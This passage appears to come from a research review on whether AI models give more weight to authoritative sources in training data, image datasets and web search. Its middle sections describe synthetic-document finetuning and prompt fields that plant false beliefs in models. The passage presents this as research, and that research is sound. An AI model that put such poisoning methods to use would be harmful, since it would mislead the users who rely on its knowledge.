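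To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to guess which tag had introduced the alias, using the model's internal numbers while it answered a question. With the standard word order, the classifier did no better than chance. The model therefore probably does not recall the tag and then decide whether to believe the definition. It could still be looking for definitions in only one place, without any record of what it ignores.

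*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) gives a more abstract description, in which the model infers that a source is reliable because that hypothesis explains its training examples. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider a similar reading, in which the tags come to mean something like "this is true" and "this is false". They find it helpful but not sufficient, since nothing in either stage rewards the model for applying those meanings to new people.

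These experiments all used toy data. In the main experiment, each tag marked statements that were either always right or always wrong about a thousand people, and every statement from a source carried its tag. Real websites are right about some things and wrong about others, and their names are usually missing from the training text. The paper lists testing the effect on real training data as future work.

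### A preference for formal writing

Web pages do keep their style when developers strip out their addresses, and models seem to have picked up preferences about style in pretraining. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote two contradictory sets of facts about each, covering birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. They put one set into five short biographies in one style, such as that of a newspaper, and the other set into five biographies in another style, such as that of a novel. They then finetuned Llama 2 on all ten and checked which version it found more probable:

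$$\text{preference}(A,B) = \frac{\text{test pairs in which } p(\text{version } A) > p(\text{version } B)}{\text{all test pairs}}$$

A model with no preference should score about 50%.

| Style A | Style B | Preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
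| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media | Novel | 50.2% |

The people were fictional and each style got the same number of biographies, so the model must already have had these preferences. It still favored newspapers over novels in 64.8% of cases when the test sentences read like a novel, so a match in style between the biographies and the test sentences doesn't explain the preferences. The strength of the preference varied by type of fact, with newspapers favored over novels for 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers.

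Other models also preferred newspapers to social media. The preference ranged from 57.2% for a DeepSeek model to 77.3% for a Pythia model, and it was stronger in larger Pythia models. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 on one style at a time, with no contradictions, it also learned facts faster from newspaper-style and scientific text.

Each exposure to an institution's careful, formal prose might therefore affect a model slightly more than an exposure to the same facts in slang. A blogger could get the same advantage by writing like a newspaper. Quality classifiers also give higher scores to Wikipedia-like writing, so a formal style may help a page both when the data is filtered and during training.

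Li and colleagues suspected that models favour formal text because it agrees with other text more often. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and started biographies with phrases such as "According to" and the name of one of the newspapers. For some people, they added biographies that named no newspaper, and varied how many agreed with each group. For other people, the model had only two conflicting biographies, one from each group.

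When support was evenly split, the model showed almost no preference between the groups. The more lopsided the support, the more the model favoured the group that the other biographies had backed. In one version, every biography cited "Global News" with a volume number either below or above 1,000, and the model even learned which range to favour.

The same method could undo a preference learned in pretraining. After finetuning on data in which novels and newspapers had equal support, the model no longer preferred newspapers. When novels had nine times as many supporting biographies as newspapers, the model preferred novels. This kind of trust is a statistical pattern that new data can change in either direction. Like the random-tag experiments, these were small finetuning experiments on invented people, and Li and colleagues did not test the idea in pretraining.

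### Famous institutions in false documents

Other research directly tests whether famous names make a claim more convincing to a model. It uses synthetic document finetuning, in which researchers train a model on machine-written documents that all assert a chosen claim, then check whether the model believes it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, for example one where bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model lists kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, then writes and revises thousands of them. For each claim, the researchers trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

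This worked well for many of the 24 claims they tried. A model trained on the cake documents used the wrong temperature when writing software for a smart oven, and factored it into its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. Such models often kept to their claims when told to reason from first principles, or when a second model argued with them for four turns. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were much less secure.

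Slocum and colleagues knew about implicit meta-learning and tested whether credible-looking documents would work better. They had a language model rewrite the finished documents in four ways, changing as little else as possible, and trained a model on each version.

| Change to the documents | Effect on belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| Real, well-known people and institutions replaced invented ones | No clear effect |
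| Believable invented people and institutions took their place | No clear effect |
| No affiliations or other signs of credibility remained | No clear effect |
| Everyday language replaced technical terms | Lower on some tests |

The drop after rewriting in everyday language was clearest on a test that gives the model highly technical descriptions, so familiarity with the vocabulary could explain some of it. That rewrite also changed more of the text and often made it generic.

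The content of the documents mattered more. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues started with documents that were vague, partly inconsistent with the claim and full of signs that they weren't real, such as unfilled placeholders for names. Making the documents consistent with the claim, or making them support it more directly, substantially raised belief in the claim, while making them look realistic had much less effect.

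This is the closest thing to a test of the museum's claim on a large model. Llama 3.3's pretraining data surely mentioned the well-known institutions many times. The conditions were also favourable according to the trends Krasheninnikov and colleagues found, because the model was large and Slocum and colleagues typically trained with batches of only eight documents. Even so, naming a respected institution had no clear benefit over naming no one.

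The experiment could have missed a modest effect. For the more plausible claims, 10,000 documents were already enough to produce strong belief, so with 40,000 a small advantage per document might not show up on the easier tests. The harder tests left more room for a difference to appear, as the drop from everyday language shows. The documents in each version also all agreed with one another, so a famous institution never contradicted an obscure one. Conflicts of that kind brought out a preference in the experiments with tags and newspapers.

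### What settles a contradiction

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) examines how models handle conflicting training documents that carry no information about their sources. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, in the same format and style. In some datasets the errors were random. In others, one false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

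Measuring a preference for the truth is harder than it looks. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over ten possible errors. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as any single error, although the model is only reproducing the even split in its training data. Krestnikov avoids this by adding up all the errors:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

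A model that only reproduces the data scores 50%. Krestnikov used the simpler comparison in the first version of the paper and withdrew three of its claims after making this correction.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct answer a share of 59.0%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% if the competing answers had the same length. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights gave similar results, with 54.5% to 56.8% for random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% for a consistent rule. Training therefore modestly favored correct answers over random errors, but not over errors that followed a consistent rule. The one exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, where the correct answer's share was 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this result.

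The result for consistent errors also held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov copied paragraphs from Wikipedia, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mixture of originals and copies did not favour the originals.

Repetition did affect which answer the model favored. It assigned the false answer a higher probability in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 100 invented people. Changing how often each name appeared with a particular fact in further training changed which of two people the model later picked, even though the prompt included both their biographies.

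This gives accurate publishers an advantage that has nothing to do with their names. Independent sources that get a painter's birthplace right all give the same town, while careless ones may give several different towns. A model will then tend to favour the right answer, which may look like a preference for the museums and encyclopedias among those sources. The advantage disappears if a popular error puts the painter in the same wrong town each time, and with enough copies of the error, the model will give that town even when museums give the right one. Krestnikov's models were small and trained mostly on mathematics, so the exact percentages may not apply to commercial models.

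### Tracing answers back to Wikipedia

Another approach is to estimate which training documents most increased the probability of a trained model's answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) did this for two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, using a sample of 5 million pretraining documents. For factual questions, Wikipedia and trivia collections were among the most influential sources.

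This result may reflect Wikipedia's contents rather than trust in the site, since Wikipedia is full of the facts needed to answer such questions. The study did not compare the same fact on Wikipedia and elsewhere, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Its results for reasoning problems suggest that content is the better one. For those problems, Stack Exchange, a set of forums where anyone can post an answer, supplied ten times as many of the top documents as its share of the training data would predict.

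In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 edits that animal-welfare advocates had made to Wikipedia articles. They argue that Wikipedia is a good place to influence models because developers give it more weight than other web text. That was true of GPT-3, which made extra passes over Wikipedia, but much less true of Olmo 3. Their experiments could not test this argument because the advocates' edits and the comparison passages all came from Wikipedia.

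Brazilek and colleagues found that influence depended on the topic. For questions about companies' animal-welfare policies, the advocates' sections made up 68% of the five most influential passages, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For other questions about the same companies, such as how many stores they have, the figure was 52%. When they finetuned a small model on the edits, it became better at predicting animal-welfare text but no better at predicting other Wikipedia text. The most influential edits tended to contain concrete, dated commitments, and the same sentences might have been just as influential on another website.

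Methods for tracing influence also have weaknesses. In the pretraining study, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to only 55% of factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites evidence that such methods often respond to surface features of a text. It notes that TrackStar, the method behind the 68% figure, is worse than a standard keyword search at finding the documents that state a fact.

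### How both sets of results could be right

The experiments in which models learned to trust a source are compatible with the one in which famous names made no difference, although nobody has directly tested the following interpretation.

Models could learn how much to trust TechNews, the random tag and the invented newspapers because each of these predicted whether a statement would agree with other documents, and the training data contained many examples. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, the name of a famous institution did not help predict this, because every document supported the same claim whether it named one or not. Any benefit from the name had to come from what the model had learned about the institution in pretraining.

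Models learn about sources' reputations in pretraining. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process pictures and text hold internal ratings of news brands, with Reuters and the BBC at the credible end and tabloids such as the Mirror at the other. When these models judged an article, the brand affected their judgment about 1.8 times as much as signs of good or bad sourcing in the text. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studies how models choose between conflicting sources in a prompt. But judging an article's credibility is a different task from learning from it. A model might use the BBC's reputation when someone asks which report to believe, yet learn from BBC and tabloid articles in much the same way during training.

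The training objective gives some reason to expect models to learn to trust some sources more than others. A model is trained to predict what a document will say next, whether or not it is true. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first stage, distinguishing the tags helped the model predict text because the training data also contained questions whose answers depended on which definitions were true. On the web, other documents on the same subject could serve the same purpose. This would require the text to retain some cue to its source, and developers usually remove the web address. The writing style remains, which would explain why Li and colleagues found that models preferred formal writing even though nobody had trained them to.

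Researchers can also create such a cue on purpose. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents about many invented facts, each document preceded by a marked field stating its fact. Afterwards, the model treated new false facts in that field somewhat as if it had learned them in training. On some tests it came close to a model finetuned on synthetic documents about the same fact, and belief kept rising with the number of training facts. The field had no prestige, but it became convincing because the documents after it had always agreed with it.

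Models may learn distrust more easily than trust. *Brand-as-Memory* found it easier to lower a model's rating of a respected brand than to raise its rating of a tabloid. This resembles the odd result in which an unfamiliar tag did better than the reliable one. The two experiments measured different things, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

Where models do favor certain sources, the effect seems weaker than that of repetition. Li and colleagues' model favored newspaper style over social media style in about 61% of comparisons. In Krestnikov's experiments, a consistent false answer won 72% of comparisons when it appeared in 60% of the solutions instead of half. The models and tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but a blogger's claim might well overcome its less trusted style by appearing on a few more pages than the museum's.

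A direct test would be to pretrain a model on contradictory claims about invented people, with one version on pages that name real museums and the other on pages that name unknown blogs. Both versions would need to be written in the same style and appear the same small number of times, because heavy repetition could hide a difference. Repeating the training without the museum and blog names would show how much of any preference came from those names.

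## How image models form a concept and whether the website matters

An image model learns from pictures and their captions, which normally don't include the website's address. Developers of open image datasets have described how they choose pictures, and none of their steps favours a picture because it comes from a museum. One common filter scores pictures for beauty and would reject most of the pictures in many museum departments. The number of captioned pictures of a concept matters much more than which website they come from.

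### How a name becomes linked to a look

Many image generators connect words to pictures with the help of CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two parts, called encoders. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, describe how training works. A program takes a batch of pictures with their captions and adjusts both encoders so that each picture's list becomes more similar to that of its own caption than to those of the other captions. For picture *x<sub>i</sub>* and its caption *y<sub>i</sub>*, the loss is

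$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{e^{\,s(x_i,\,y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,s(x_i,\,y_j)/\tau}}$$

where *s* is the cosine between the two lists, the sum covers every caption in the batch, and τ sets how much small differences count. A second term does the same for each caption against all the pictures. If a batch contains a photograph of Herndon and the captions "Holly Herndon", "a lighthouse" and "a red bicycle", the update moves the photograph toward her name and away from the other two.

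The generator itself is usually a diffusion model, which learns to draw by repairing damaged pictures. The training program adds random noise to a picture, and the model estimates the noise from the damaged picture and the encoded caption. In the standard version, the loss is

$$\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,\, t,\, c) \rVert^2$$

where ε is the noise, ε<sub>θ</sub> the model's estimate of it, *x<sub>t</sub>* the damaged picture, *t* the amount of damage and *c* the encoded caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's prompt. As with text, the loss has no term for the website.

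The model links Herndon's name to red hair and a blunt fringe because these recur in the photographs captioned with it, while the rooms, clothes and lighting vary. In general, it links a name to roughly the features that pictures captioned with that name share and other pictures lack.

Herndon and Dryhurst write on the Whitney Museum's page for the artwork that their technique for examining image models' concept of Herndon later became known as textual inversion. It starts with a trained image model and a few pictures of a subject. A program adds a new word and adjusts only the list of numbers that represents it, until a prompt with that word produces images similar to the pictures. The model's weights stay fixed, so the new word can only produce what the model could already draw.

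### How developers choose the pictures

LAION-5B, which the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022, is the best-documented dataset behind well-known image generators. It contains 5.85 billion pairs of pictures and captions, and both Stable Diffusion and Midjourney trained on parts of it. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues started from Common Crawl (*LAION-5B*, 2022), so well-linked sites had whatever advantage its crawler gives them. They searched the archived pages for pictures with alt text, the descriptions site owners add for screen readers and search engines.

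The requirement for alt text favours websites that supply it. Buschek and Thorp report in *Models All The Way Down* that fewer than 40% of pictures on the web have alt text. SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations, seems to add it automatically from the words on each slide. Sellers on the shopping platform Shopify write it to rank higher in searches. Museums that write alt text for blind visitors also benefit, but a picture without it is excluded at this first step, however reputable the museum.

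Next, Schuhmann and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its alt text. They discarded English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the roughly 50 billion pairs. Buschek and Thorp calculate that raising the cut-off by 0.01 would have removed another 937 million pairs, or 16% of the dataset. They also found that pictures containing printed words that repeat the caption tend to score highest.

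The matching score doesn't take the web address into account, but filtering by it keeps a much larger share of the pairs from some websites than from others. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined a filter that keeps the best-matching 30% of the pairs collected for DataComp. Pairs from stock-photo sites passed most often, at a rate 20 percentage points above the next category. Shopping sites were also prominent among the 20 websites with the highest pass rates. A set of popular news sites had an above-average pass rate, especially the American and British ones, but the rate for the broader category of news and media was below average.

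These differences probably come from the captions and the kinds of picture. Stock agencies sell pictures through literal descriptions, which tend to score well under the filter. A painting captioned only with a poetic title could score badly even on a great museum's website. Hong and colleagues also suggest that CLIP may give higher scores to pictures like those it was trained on, but OpenAI has not released that training set.

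Developers also remove pictures that are too small or unsafe. Gadre and colleagues discarded about 19% of their downloaded pairs as unsafe, then blurred every face a detector found in the rest. A model trained on the blurred version could learn Herndon's hair but very little of her face.

A newer dataset, *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), shows how much a developer may then discard. It combines several existing collections, including the English part of LAION-5B, with pictures made by image models.

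| Step | Pictures left | Does the website's name count? |
|---|---|---|
| Collections before filtering | 2.9 billion | – |
| Size, beauty score and first removal of duplicates | 121.1 million | no |
| Safety | 118.6 million | no |
| Further duplicates | 111.5 million | no |
| Size again, blocked websites and watermarks | 103.8 million | yes, to exclude |

The website's name mattered only in the last step, when a blocklist of picture suppliers removed 2.42 million pictures. Most came from stock-photo companies, but the list also covered the news agencies Reuters, AFP and AP, which many people would call authoritative. Aubin and colleagues used the list to include fewer pictures from suppliers known to restrict the use of their work, and did not consider accuracy or reputation.

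When removing near-duplicates, they kept the version with the highest resolution and beauty score. If a museum posts a small picture of a painting and someone pins a larger scan to Pinterest, the Pinterest copy may be kept instead of the museum's.

### Museum pictures and the beauty score

The beauty score comes from the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small model that uses CLIP's numbers to estimate how much people would like a picture. It was trained on ratings by users of a photography contest website and members of online AI art communities, and on pictures of logos. *MONET* requires a score of at least 5 for pictures from its two largest sources. According to Buschek and Thorp, Midjourney used pictures with scores of 5 or more to refine its model.

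In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran this predictor on 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 3,284, or 1.3%, scored 6 or more, and 177 reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. In 15 of the museum's 19 departments, the median score was below 5, so at least half of the pictures in each would fail *MONET*'s test.

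| Met department | Pictures | Median score | Scored 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 |
| Modern and Contemporary Art | 865 | 4.73 | 11 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 |

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor gives higher scores to flat, figurative pictures than to photographs of objects, which would explain part of the pattern. In a second collection, from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, it also scored realistic paintings higher than abstract ones. All 170 paintings by Antoine Blanchard scored 6 or more, compared with 65 of Pablo Picasso's 762 and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. The low score for modern art suggests that the Whitney's collection may also score low, though the Met's sample of modern art is small.

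### Which websites supply the pictures

Buschek and Thorp counted the pairs that some websites contributed to LAION-5B, but they give no count for a museum. The last row of the table therefore uses a generous estimate, which assumes that each of the Met's 249,351 pictures entered the dataset once.

| Website | Pairs in LAION-5B | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 155 million | 2.6% |
| Shopify | 140 million | 2.4% |
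| SlidePlayer | 72 million | 1.2% |
| The Met, if all its pictures entered | 0.25 million | 0.004% |

Even on that assumption, Pinterest would have supplied about 620 times as many pictures as one of the world's largest museums. Some of Pinterest's pictures show works from museums, but its users wrote the captions.

Raising the minimum beauty score changes which websites supply the most pairs. Taylor and colleagues looked at the roughly 1.2 billion English pairs with a score of at least 4.5. The 25 most common domains, mostly shops, stock-photo sites and web hosts, supplied 36% of them. Among the roughly 625,000 pairs that scored 6.5 or more, the top 25 domains supplied 52%. About half of these domains were not in the first top 25, and most of the new ones were sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell work, such as DeviantArt and Redbubble.

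Willison's *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* describes a sample between these two, a searchable database of 12,096,835 pairs with a score of at least 6. Pinterest supplied about 8.5% of the pairs, and Wikimedia, which hosts Wikipedia's pictures, supplied about 0.6%. Fine Art America, a shop for prints and posters, supplied nearly ten times as many as Wikimedia.

Dryhurst knew of this pattern before the Whitney project. His organization, Spawning, had built a tool that lets artists search LAION-5B for their work. In The Art Newspaper's *Digital Editions* (2023), he said that the "vast majority" of the images came from Pinterest, stock-photo collections and WordPress. In the counts above, even the 25 largest domains supplied only about a third of the 1.2 billion pairs, which suggests that he exaggerated. But nothing in his description suggests that museums had a privileged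 place in the dataset.

### How many pictures a model needs

Some research supports Herndon's remark that a person needs enough pictures online to cross a threshold. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) define the imitation threshold as the smallest number of training pictures from which a model can draw a person or an artist's style recognizably. Measuring it directly would mean training the same model repeatedly with different numbers of pictures of one person. They estimate that this could cost $10 million for a single person or style, so they compared many people and styles in existing models.

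They chose 400 celebrities, 400 politicians, 400 classical art styles and 400 modern ones, then took four steps:

1. They searched the captions in the training data for each name and used a recognition program to check the pictures. On average, only 60% of the pictures whose captions mentioned a person or style really showed it.
2. They had each model draw 1,000 pictures per name, 200 from each of five prompts.
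3. They measured how similar these were to the training pictures of the same person or style.
4. They sorted the names by number of training pictures and used a statistical method to find where similarity first jumped.

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical styles | Modern styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

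The paper's summary puts the thresholds at 200 to 600 pictures, but three of its thresholds for styles are lower. Fifteen people rated drawings of 40 celebrities, and their ratings broadly supported the method, agreeing with the celebrity threshold in 82.5% of cases. The models date from 2022, and Verma and colleagues do not claim that the numbers apply to other models.

The method assumes that every picture of a person contributes equally, so it could not have detected extra weight for pictures from museums. The exceptions show that some pictures contribute more than others. The dataset held 706 pictures of Cacee Cobb, well over the threshold, but Stable Diffusion drew her poorly. She was alone in only six of them, so the model probably had trouble matching her name to her face. Politicians may have a lower threshold than celebrities for the same reason. Among people with fewer than 1,000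 pictures, politicians appear alone about twice as often as celebrities.

Counting a person's pictures by name can also miss some of them. The actor Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172 pictures, yet the model drew her fairly well. Another 12,177 captions used the spelling "Thandie", which the text encoder represents almost identically. Most of the people the models drew surprisingly well had an alias like this. Verma and colleagues did not examine websites, but the explanations they found concern the contents of the picture and the wording of the caption, which a blogger can control as fully as a museum can.

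Few websites could reach such a threshold on their own. A site would have to publish an unusual number of pictures of one person, as the Whitney did. In *Multimodal C4* (2023), a dataset of web pages with their pictures, 571 million pictures came from 4.9 million domains, an average of 116 each, and half of the domains had seven or fewer.

### An estimate for the Whitney pictures

The artwork has 60,903 pictures, which is 167 times the celebrity threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 116 times that for version 2.1. If all of them reached a training dataset with Herndon's name attached, they would be more than enough to teach a model to depict an unknown person. But dataset builders discard most of the images they collect. The table below applies average rates from LAION-5B and *MONET*, and assumes that crawlers found every picture.

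| Stage | Share kept | Pictures left |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by visitors | – | 60,903 |
| LAION-5B's selection | about 10% | about 6,100 |
| *MONET*'s further selection from LAION | 2.2% | about 134 |

The first result is far above every threshold that Verma and colleagues found for people, and the second is below all of them. So whether the project could work depends heavily on which filters a developer uses. The rates are averages over billions of very different pictures, so the true numbers could be much higher or lower. Pictures of a red-haired woman probably match the caption "Holly Herndon" better than most web pictures match their captions, since CLIP seems to identify her by her hair. Nobody has published beauty scores for the pictures.

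The models' training data also already included pictures of Herndon, which would weaken the effect of the new ones. If 1,000 ordinary photographs of her had passed the same filters, 6,100 new pictures of the hairy character would make up 86% of the training images of her. With 134 new pictures, the share would be 12%, and the model might barely change how it draws her.

Several other conditions could matter more than these rates:

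- **Crawling.** LAION-5B's method finds a picture only if the archived page contains an ordinary image tag with alt text. If the gallery loads its pictures with a script after the page opens, or if the museum blocks the crawler, the count falls to zero. Neither the museum nor the artists explain how the gallery delivers its pictures.
- **Captions.** The caption with Herndon's name has to be in the alt text to survive LAION's method. The artwork's page describes the photograph of the costume as a woman in a blue outfit with a huge red wig, without naming her. A picture with only that description would teach a model about wigs.
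- **Machine-written captions.** Aubin and colleagues had several models write new captions for every picture in *MONET*, because fuller descriptions improve training. A captioning model that doesn't recognize Herndon might write "a woman in a green suit with long orange braids". Training on that caption alone would break the link to her name.
- **Near-duplicates.** *MONET* merges two pictures if a program that detects copies gives them a similarity of 0.75 or more. This catches crops, mirror images and changes of colour, but keeps different pictures of the same subject. The character in a forest and the character on a horse would probably both stay.
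- **Filters against AI-made pictures.** None of *MONET*'s filters removes pictures for being AI-made, and about 13% of the dataset consists of AI-made pictures that its developers added on purpose. In their tests, models trained on a mixture of real and AI-made pictures did well, but one trained only on AI-made pictures produced worse and less varied results. Other developers may be stricter.

The museum's reputation affects this estimate only at the crawling stage, where links may bring more of a site's pages into the archive. It may also have led to more pictures, because visitors made them and a work in the Whitney Biennial attracts visitors.

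No one appears to have published a test of whether later models draw "Holly Herndon" differently. The Conversation (2025) mentions what Midjourney produces for her name, but only to illustrate the artwork's theme, and doesn't compare models from before and after the artwork. The Whitney Museum's page still says only that the pictures "potentially" become part of a dataset. A change in the drawings would also be hard to trace to the museum. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) reports on a framework by two MIT researchers for how hard it may be to trace an AI-made picture to any specific source.

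### What companies disclose about image models

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, disclosed that it had trained early versions on LAION's datasets, which made much of the research above possible. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, it describes the training data only as "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". Taylor and colleagues think that criticism and lawsuits may have made developers more secretive.

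OpenAI's secrecy about CLIP also affects datasets filtered with it, even when their developers publish everything else. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs that it collected with 500,000 web queries, according to Hong and colleagues, but it released neither the pairs nor a full account of how it chose them. If many came from museums, CLIP might have learned to match museum pictures with their captions unusually well. LAION-5B would then have kept more of those pictures, although nobody at LAION had chosen to favour museums. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that CLIP favours stock photographs instead, but without OpenAI's list of sources, outsiders cannot tell how much of that preference came from CLIP's training data.

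## Trusted sources that a model reads while answering

Chatbots that search the web often cite well-known institutions. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) describes an audit of AI search tools in which Wikipedia received 15.2% of the citations to the 25 most-cited domains, and government sites together received 33.0%. These systems retrieve pages after the user asks a question, so their citations depend mainly on what the search tool found and how the model used that text. The figures are therefore not proof that models give such sites more weight in training.

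### From a search to a citation

A model with a search tool first turns the user's question into search queries. The tool returns a list of pages, and a program adds text from them to the prompt, which is all the text the model is given to answer from. The model then writes an answer and links to some of the pages. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) notes that the order of the results may itself favour trusted domains, so a preference for trusted sites can enter before the model reads any of the pages.

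Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, recorded the searches behind a chatbot's citations. They sent 651 questions about American home internet providers to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, with its search tool switched on, and repeated this 13 times. The model cited 22,315 addresses, all of which its own search had returned. For a typical question, it consulted 26 pages and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages its search ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

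Part of this advantage comes from a source's position in the list. When Chen and Koudas showed the model eight sources in different orders, it cited the same source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite showed no such effect.

### Which sources a model believes

Researchers can remove the search step by writing the prompt themselves. *Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 models whose weights are public, using 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and things. The tables in each pair disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user, and measured

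$$\text{preference} = P(A \text{ with sources named}) - P(A \text{ with no sources named})$$

where *P(A)* is the probability that the model gives to the version in table A. Subtracting the second term removes any preference for the answer itself. They also showed every pair in both orders.

Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual, and governments ranked first overall, followed by newspapers. All the models tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

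Repetition reversed the models' ranking of government and social media sources. When the prompt contained a social media user's table twice and the government's table once, every model favoured the user's version. The average shift was 30 percentage points, although the second copy added no information and named the same user. Attributing the two copies to different users produced a shift of 34 points. When the researchers instead put both users' names above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's version. The models evidently responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed.

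Real names have similar effects. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by giving them pairs of articles with the same content but different publishers and asking which was better. Several models strongly preferred certain publishers, and they largely agreed on which ones. The preferences depended on the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but 19% of the time for computer vision papers.

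*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in live searches for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers compared pairs of results in which one met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and counted only cases where the model selected exactly one. If the worse result came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the model typically chose the worse one 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it did so 2% of the time. Hiding the sites' names weakened the preference, and putting a favoured site's name on the same result made models choose it more often.

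Publishers' names do not always matter this much. In another experiment, Chen and Koudas asked models to rank five products using fixed descriptions and excerpts from third-party pages. Compared with asking the same question again, revealing the brands' names changed the OpenAI model's top three 2.1 times as much, while revealing the publishers' names changed it only 1.3 times as much.

The models must have learned in training that a civil registry is more reliable than an anonymous account, because these prompts don't include that information. But they could have learned it from blogs that describe official records as reliable, so the preference doesn't show that official pages themselves were given more weight in training.

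Later training stages also affect how much models defer to documents. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026), Li, Chu and colleagues tested 27 models with claims attributed either to a user or to a document. In the Llama family, users' claims had 1.19 times as much influence as documents' claims after pretraining, but only 0.85 times as much in the versions that Meta had trained further to follow instructions. In a similar stage, Song and colleagues rewarded models for choosing better results. When those results came more often from one site, the models learned to favour that site.

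### When a claim of authority is enough

A source can influence a model even if it is unnamed. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and added a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of the models, the note reversed between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave no more wrong answers with the note than without it. In all five models with public weights, a hedged suggestion of the same wrong answer had less effect than the "verified" note.

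The endorser's stated rank matters too. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) added one-line endorsements to exam questions. Without an endorsement, a small DeepSeek reasoning model answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly. Endorsing a wrong answer lowered this by 1.9 percentage points when the endorsement was attributed to a first-year medical student, and by 35.6 points when it was attributed to a board-certified physician.

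Companies already try to train models not to agree with users' mistakes. To see whether deference to sources is the same problem, Kumar and Chopra compared the "verified source" note with a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. They averaged a model's internal numbers over prompts with the note and over prompts without it. The difference between the averages is a direction, a pattern of change that the note tends to cause. They found a direction for the user's claim in the same way, then removed one direction at a time while the model worked:

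$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

Here *h* is the list of internal numbers at one point in the model, and *v̂* is the direction, scaled to length 1. The table shows how much each removal changed the rate of wrong answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with a wrong source | Agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
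| GPT-OSS | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
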